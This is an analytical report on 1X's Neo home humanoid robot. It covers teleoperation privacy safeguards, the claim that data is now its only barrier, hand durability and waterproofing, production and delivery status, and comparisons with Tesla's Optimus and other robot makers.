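1X offers several safeguards. Owners choose the hours when operators may take control, and 1X promises to blur the faces of people who don't want to appear on video, according to the Israeli news site Ynetnews. Owners can also mark rooms as no-go zones. Oitzman (2025) wrote in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* that Neo will never enter these rooms, while Ynetnews wrote that the ban applies to remote control. Rings around Neo's ears light up while an operator is in control, according to 1X's statement in Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes*. According to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home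 chore prayers* (2025), 1X also says that it does not sell the data or use it to build profiles of owners, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve Neo.

These measures help but leave gaps. Blurring hides a face but not a bank letter on the table or a conversation in the next room. A no-go zone can keep the bathroom private, but Fortune (2025) gives cleaning the bathroom as an example of a job that requires an operator, so an owner who wants the robot to clean it has to let an operator see inside. Opting out of training doesn't stop the operator from seeing the room during a session.

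Kathleen McGee, a lawyer and former head of the New York Attorney General's internet and technology bureau, described two further problems to TechRadar. Once a company has trained a model on someone's data, removing the effect is almost impossible, so an owner who has second thoughts cannot fully withdraw. Police with a warrant, lawyers with a subpoena and hackers might also obtain data that an owner thought was private.

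1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the company's website and orders and does not mention Neo's cameras. It therefore doesn't specify how long 1X keeps video from the home or who can replay it. Buyers may get separate terms with the robot, which would need to specify both.

TechRadar also asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot that learns from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 340 called it awful and a breach of privacy, 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a robot housekeeper, and only 48 were happy to let Neo train in their homes. The respondents chose to take part and may not resemble Neo's buyers. 1X still has a commercial reason to care about such doubts, because Neo learns less if many owners opt out.

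### Is data the only barrier left?

In July 1X wrote that the new hands "make data the only barrier to capabilities". If that is right, Neo should get better at housework as more robots do more of it.

The argument is strongest for tasks like picking up a raspberry. A video of a person doing this shows where the fingers went, but not how hard they pressed. Neo's recording would also include the force at every joint and the pressure and shear at the skin, so a policy could learn how hard it can press before the raspberry bursts. 1X calls such a grasp "pre-labeled" because nobody has to add the force data afterwards.

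Many robots would also produce more grasping data. 1X says it can make 10,000 hands this year, enough for 5,000 robots. Even 1,000 robots, each working for an hour a day, would record 14 times as much in one day as the 70 hours of Neo recordings behind the January video model. They would also encounter rare failures more often. A failure that happens once in a thousand grasps would probably not occur in 200 laboratory attempts, but it would occur about 200 times a day if a thousand robots each made 200 grasps daily.

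But force readings do not show whether Neo did the job properly. Neo can grip a shirt correctly and still put it in the bin instead of the laundry basket. A person or another model still has to judge the result before the policy can learn from it.

A hand with more joints also takes more learning to control, though less than the number of possible hand shapes suggests. If every joint could take only three positions, the 22 in Neo's fingers and palm would allow about 31 billion shapes, compared with three for a simple gripper. But most of those shapes are useless, and many joints normally move together. Chen and colleagues' policy needed only 100 demonstrations to score 60% at closing a zip. That is a lot of skill from little data, but not enough for everyday use.

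Teleoperating the hand may be a bigger problem, because operators supply many of the training examples. 1X has acknowledged, in writing about walking, that it is hard to produce rich, natural movement from the coarse commands of joysticks and virtual-reality controllers. Controlling 22 finger joints poses a similar problem. Headset cameras can track the operator's fingers instead, but they worked less well than gloves in the POMDAR tests. An operator who cannot feel the raspberry also has to guess how hard to squeeze, and Neo would then record a poor grip, even though its measurements are very precise. In July 1X did not explain how its operators command the fingers or whether they can feel what Neo touches.

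The January model was meant to reduce the need for operators by learning from internet video, but video doesn't record touch. A hand holding a full carton of milk looks much like a hand holding an empty one. The world model starts with a single image and infers Neo's movements from pairs of images, so it has no direct information about the carton's weight. This may be one reason Neo failed to pour cereal, although poor depth perception and the older hands are also possible causes.

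By July 1X was writing that vision alone is "insufficient for many tasks", which makes its January hopes for internet video less convincing for the delicate work the new hands are supposed to do. Neo will have to learn much of that work from robots with a sense of touch, and 1X had built only hundreds of the hands when it announced them. Redwood looks better suited to touch data because it already takes joint forces as an input.

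It is less clear that more data would make Neo reliable. 1X wants robots to practise by themselves, keep their successful attempts and train on them, and says that any success rate above zero is enough to start. At a 30% success rate, a thousand attempts would give Neo 300 good examples. For pouring cereal it might get none, and an operator would have to demonstrate the task.

DroneXL expects Neo to improve exponentially, with autonomy becoming practical by about the ten-thousandth robot. But extra data often helps less as the total grows. If Neo's failure rate were inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, for instance, cutting the rate from 5% to 0.5% would take a hundred times as much data. 1X has not published figures that would show which pattern Neo follows.

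The strongest evidence that Neo needs changes to its system as well as more data is 1X's own January account, in which the company also called for faster computing, better depth perception and a memory for longer tasks. More recordings would not shorten the 11 seconds that Neo waits for a video. 1X may well solve these problems, and may already have made progress since January.

A weaker version of the claim, that the hands no longer hold Neo back, is more plausible and easier to test. Skilled operators could try twenty household chores with the new hands. If they succeeded at chores the policy failed, the hands would be good enough for those chores and the problem would be the software. To test whether more data would fix the software, 1X could train the same policy on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours of recordings, then publish how often each version puts away a wine glass without breaking it.

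## Durability, production and use in homes

A home robot repeats a few movements thousands of times a week, often with wet or greasy hands, so a hand that works well at first may work badly a year later. 1X has tried to address this concern with bench tests, in which a machine bends a joint back and forth until the joint fails or the engineers stop the test. The company reports that wrist joints have lasted "well beyond 2 million cycles under high loads". It also says that complete finger assemblies have gone through "millions" of cycles and that the drive units have run at extreme temperatures.

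1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), published on 30 April, gives a larger figure of more than 20 million cycles for the company's reliability laboratory, but this is apparently the total for everything the laboratory had tested. Ten joints that each ran for two million cycles would be enough to reach it.

### From cycles to years

How long two million cycles would last in a home depends on how busy the robot is. Suppose Neo works through one battery charge a day, about four hours, and grasps something every 19 seconds. That makes 750 grasps. If each one takes four wrist movements (to reach, turn, place and return), the wrist moves 3,000 times a day and gets to two million after

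2,000,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 667 days,

or a little over 1.8 years. A lightly used robot that made 1,000 movements a day would take five and a half years, and a very busy one that made 10,000 would take less than seven months. The fingers may do better by this measure. A finger that closed once per grasp would need more than seven years to complete two million cycles, though turning screws or bulbs would use them up faster.

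Neo's wrist may well last longer than 1.8 years. 1X does not report that any wrist failed, so two million cycles may be where the count stood in July. As a rule of thumb, a ball bearing's life varies with the inverse cube of the load, so halving the load gives about eight times as many turns. Holding a 2-kilogram saucepan takes less than a third of the wrist's stated torque. If 1X tested the wrist near its limit, ordinary cooking would wear its bearings far more slowly than the test did. But the company does not state the test load or define a cycle, which could mean one of the wrist's three movements or all of them.

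1X also does not say how many wrists it tested. If ten wrists reached two million cycles without a failure, up to 26% of all wrists could still fail earlier, by the same calculation as for robots that succeed at every attempt. With 60 wrists, the limit would be about 5%, and at that rate about 500 of 10,000 hands would fail early.

Honda gives slightly more detail about its own hand, which has 16 driven joints. According to Honda's *Multi-Fingered Hand*, it has completed more than 450,000 cycles under various fingertip loads, including 24,000 in which it lifted 5 kilograms. At 20 such lifts a day, a buyer would take more than three years to reach 24,000. Honda's total is less than a quarter of 1X's wrist figure, but the two totals don't show which hand is tougher because the companies tested different joints under different loads.

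### How a kitchen differs from a test bench

A test machine usually repeats one clean movement. In a kitchen, sugar and flour get into gaps, grease degrades some polymers, and a finger that catches on a drawer handle bends sideways, which its joint may not be built for. Holding a steady load also causes wear. If Neo holds a heavy shopping bag for ten minutes, the load stretches its cords even though its wrist completes no cycles.

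The skin may wear out before the joints do. Elon Musk described the difficulty on Tesla's earnings call in October, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). Fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but also survive constant rubbing, and a robot's skin cannot heal. On Neo, damage to the skin could also damage the touch sensors. After a year of scraping against forks and oven trays, a fingertip might still bend perfectly but no longer detect a slipping glass. 1X says the hands "maintain performance" after millions of interactions but does not say whether it checked the sensors as well as the joints.

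### What IP68 means

1X rates the hands IP68 and says Neo can wash them as a person would. The rating comes from IEC 60529, an international standard for how well a casing keeps out solids and water. The 6 means no dust gets in. The 8 means the casing withstands continuous immersion under conditions the manufacturer sets, which must be harsher than the half hour under a metre of water required for a 7. Two IP68 products may therefore have passed quite different tests. 1X has not published the depth or duration behind its rating, or named a laboratory that did the testing.

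If the rating holds, it is very useful. A robot that has handled raw chicken must wash before it makes a salad, and rinsing its hands under the tap is much easier than changing gloves. Immersion is also a harsher test than most washing-up.

But the immersion test uses plain water and doesn't measure how the seals age. Washing-up adds heat, detergent and movement. Neo's soft skin has to flex over 22 moving joints, and one nick from a vegetable knife could let water in. A more relevant test would put a hand through a million finger cycles in warm, soapy water and then repeat the immersion. 1X's "food-safe" claim concerns the materials, which the IP code doesn't cover, and 1X does not name the standard they meet.

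### Knocks and falls

In 1X's impact films, the backdrivable fingers yield when a hammer hits them, when a drawer closes on them and when they collide with Styrofoam. This protects the hand, and it also protects a child whose fingers are in the drawer. The company does not state how fast the hammer was moving or how many times it hit the same hand. Honda, by contrast, says its hand can detect and absorb a collision at 1.23 metres a second.

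A fall would be much worse than any of these knocks. A half-kilogram hammer moving at 3 metres a second carries about 2 joules of energy, while Neo's 30-kilogram body would release about 235 joules if it toppled and its centre of mass dropped by 80 centimetres. The hands would take only part of this energy, but Neo may put them out first, as a person who trips does. Neo's near-fall at the dishwasher in 2025 suggests that the risk is real.

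AGILINK, a Chinese maker of robot hands, has designed a hand to withstand falls. It has a metal casing under moulded silicone, and the company tested it with swinging weights, free falls and sideways collisions, according to Gasgoo's *AGILINK Raises Hundreds of Millions*. AGILINK intends the hand for small humanoids that do handstands and cartwheels. Neo's hand has a harder job, because it must survive falls and also be sensitive enough to feel a grape.

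### Repair and replacement

1X has said very little about repair. Its July announcement lists "serviceability" among the reasons for the hand's layout, but does not say whether an owner could replace a hand at home, what a new one would cost, or how long Neo would be unusable.

With so many joints, the answer matters even if each joint is reliable. Suppose every one of the 25 had a 1% chance of needing repair in a year, independently of the others. The chance that a robot got through the year without any hand repairs would be

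0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61,

so about four owners in ten would need at least one.

The only reported price for a hand that wears out is for Tesla's, and the source is weak. Particle.news' *Tesla pushes back Optimus design freeze* summarises a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, which cited someone in Tesla's supply chain. Hands that Tesla used in training for parcel sorting reportedly lasted about six weeks and cost more than $6,000 each. At that rate, one robot would wear out more than $100,000 worth of hands in a year.

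Neo's hands must cost much less than $6,000 each to make, or a pair would account for more than half the robot's price. They would also do easier work than sorting parcels. But a subscriber pays 1X $5,988 a year, so replacing even one hand at $6,000 would use up the whole amount.

Tesla has responded by developing a "sensing glove" that can be swapped quickly, instead of building the touch sensors into the hand, according to *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026), which cites The Information's reporting. 1X moulds its sensors into the soft "flesh" and outer gloves of Neo's hands. A worn fingertip might be a cheap repair if those gloves come off, but could require a new hand if they don't.

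### How many hands and robots

1X makes the hands in Hayward, California, in a 58,000-square-foot factory that it equipped in three months. By the end of April it had hired more than 200 people there and made 17,000 motors. If that count includes hand motors, it was enough for fewer than 400 robots, since each Neo needs at least 44 motors for its fingers and palms.

In July 1X wrote that it had made "hundreds" of the new hands and had the capacity to make 10,000 in 2026. It has not published a later production count. To go from fewer than 1,000 hands on 9 July to 10,000 by the end of December, it would have had to make at least 360 a week on average.

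That would equip 5,000 robots, with no spares. Yet The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* gives the factory's capacity as 10,000 robots in its first year, which would need 20,000 hands. 1X has not explained the difference, but the two figures probably cover different periods. In April, 1X described its Hayward factory as "ramping toward" 10,000 robots a year, which is a production rate, not a forecast for 2026. If production rose steadily from zero at the end of April to that rate at the end of December, the factory would make about 3,300 robots in 2026. They would need about 6,700 hands, leaving a third of the 10,000 as spares.

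1X has more orders than it can fill quickly. Customers reserved 10,000 Neos in the first five days, although they paid only a small refundable deposit, which is a weak commitment to buy. In December 2025, the investment firm EQT agreed to place up to 10,000 Neos between 2026 and 2030 with companies it owns, for use in factories, warehouses, healthcare and building services. 1X wants to make more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, with help from a second factory in San Carlos.

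### Has anyone received one?

1X kept the first robots from Hayward for development, testing in employees' homes, and stocking parts in the factory. Oitzman (2026), in *1X begins production of NEO humanoids in California facility*, confirmed in May that the line was supplying these programmes and that public deliveries had not started. heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of the year as the target.

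1X promised only that the first Neos would ship in 2026. In April it warned customers who had reserved a robot that some of them would wait longer, so a few deliveries in December would fulfill the promise.

*Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described Neo as "upcoming" on 3 November and repeated Børnich's pledge to get it into homes in 2026. As of 5 December, there appears to be no credible public report of a delivery to a paying customer. 1X may have delivered a few robots quietly, but it has not publicly confirmed any deliveries.

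Any customer who receives a Neo should get the new hands, but which hands the employees have is less clear. The factory was already making a 22-joint hand in April, with a promise of "more on those soon", which suggests it was the new design. But 1X had not yet fitted the new hands to the robot when Koetsier interviewed Sleeper, so employees who took a Neo home in the spring probably started with older hands.

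No owner's review or independent home test of the new hands seems to exist either. The Wall Street Journal tested Neo before the new hands were introduced. 1X has not published results from its employees' homes, though these could already be useful. If 100 employees each used Neo for 90 days at 3,000 wrist movements a day, each wrist would make 270,000 movements. That is too few to test the two-million figure, but enough to reveal faulty seals, torn skin and cords that come loose early. Employees are not typical customers, since they know how the robot works and can get a broken one fixed at the office.

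The most recent video of Neo in a home shows a use that doesn't require hands. In the video, which Sleeper posted in the autumn, a Neo head without a body sits on some books and chooses a film on an Apple TV. He described the head as a factory defect, and Koetsier writes that some of his colleagues use such heads to control their houses.

Building a field record will take time even if deliveries start this month. A Neo delivered on 31 December 2026 and making 3,000 wrist movements a day would not reach two million until autumn 2028.

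### What Tesla's delay suggests

Tesla has built more humanoids than 1X has shown, and its experience is a warning about the durability of hands. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays The Information's report that Tesla went from building a few dozen Optimus robots a week in the spring to several hundred a week in August. Tesla kept most of them for testing, training and collecting data. Those in its factories worked in supervised areas on tasks that engineers had programmed. The hands were fragile, and the version that Tesla intends to sell still had to pass stricter durability tests.

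On a call on 21 October, Musk said that Tesla would start delivering Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027. He listed the AI, the mechanical design and reliability as problems to solve first, and wanted a robot that would not wear out after a month. A Tesla engineer named the hand as one of the hardest parts, and Musk agreed that it was the main issue. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), a Chinese account of the call, adds that most of the robot's other electromechanical design had largely settled. By 4 December, Musk expected large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*.

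This makes it harder to accept 1X's claim to have removed the hardware limit on the company's word alone. Tesla's hand apparently has a similar design to Neo's, and Tesla has far more money to spend on it. Tesla's problems also became clearer as it made more robots. 1X announced its success after making hundreds of hands, which may be too few to reveal rare faults or bad batches of parts.

However, Tesla's trouble doesn't prove that Neo's hands will fail. Some of it comes from custom gears, and Neo's low gear ratios should put less strain on its gears. Tesla also wants Optimus to do industrial work, some of it around the clock, while Neo is meant for homes. At four hours a day, Neo would take six months to work the 720 hours in a month of nonstop use. A hand that wore out too soon for a factory might be tolerable in a home if it were cheap to replace.

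Tesla's experience also counts against the other half of 1X's claim, that data is now the only barrier. Tangermann writes that Optimus can take days to learn a basic task, despite hundreds of thousands of hours of training data. Better hands might make each of those hours more useful, as 1X argues. But Musk also said that Tesla was still working on the architecture of its AI, so a large amount of data has evidently not been enough. Tesla now plans to gather more data by having 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy, while also changing the AI and the hand.

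### Other makers' shipments

Chinese companies have already shipped far more hands than 1X, which presents its production line as a strategic advantage. AGILINK claimed in June to have shipped more than 8,000, and raised the total to more than 15,000 in a press release on 30 September (AGILINK, 2026). Linkerbot announced in December 2025 that it had shipped its ten-thousandth hand, and said it was producing more than 1,000 a month (*10,000 Dexterous Hands Shipped, $150 Million Raised*, 2025).

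The companies reported these totals themselves. Linkerbot's hands range from 6 to 42 degrees of freedom, so many of them may be much simpler than Neo's. Still, the totals show that companies can make robot hands by the thousand, though not how many of those hands still work. 1X's hands could turn out to be better for housework, but the company can't yet cite numbers as evidence.

Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports an estimate by Linkerbot's founder, Alex Zhou, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide last year, but that only a few thousand are working. Customers bought most of the others for entertainment.

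The best-documented workplace for humanoid robots is a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, where Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates since 2024. Agility listed three robots there in October and reports that they are about 98% accurate while working. At that rate, Neo would make about 15 mistakes in a day of 750 grasps, ranging from dropped socks to broken glasses.

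Neither company has published how many hours each robot worked at the site or how often a person had to help. Nexithon Technologies found that no humanoid maker publishes these figures. After two years of moving crates through one warehouse, the robots have not yet earned back their cost, according to GXO's chief executive. 1X has a lot to prove, because its robot would have to work in thousands of different kitchens.

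1X could catch up on operating hours quickly, though. Agility reports 65,000 hours across all its sites. A thousand Neos each working four hours a day would pass that in less than three weeks. If 1X published the breakdowns and interventions along with the hours, it would soon have a better public record than any competitor.

### How far off a useful home robot might be

In August, Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, suggested that the breakthrough for humanoid robots would come when a robot in an unfamiliar home could do about 80% of the various tasks it was given by voice or text. International Business Times' *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade* (2026) reports that he expects this in two to three years if progress is fast, and in five to ten if it is slow.

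Wang spoke the day after Unitree's shares closed 460% above their offer price, when he had a strong commercial reason to sound optimistic. That makes his caution more believable, but his estimate is still one person's guess, with a very wide range. It doesn't contradict 1X's claim about the hands, because his milestone is for the whole robot. But if he is right, people who buy a Neo now could wear out its first pair of hands before the software can make full use of them.
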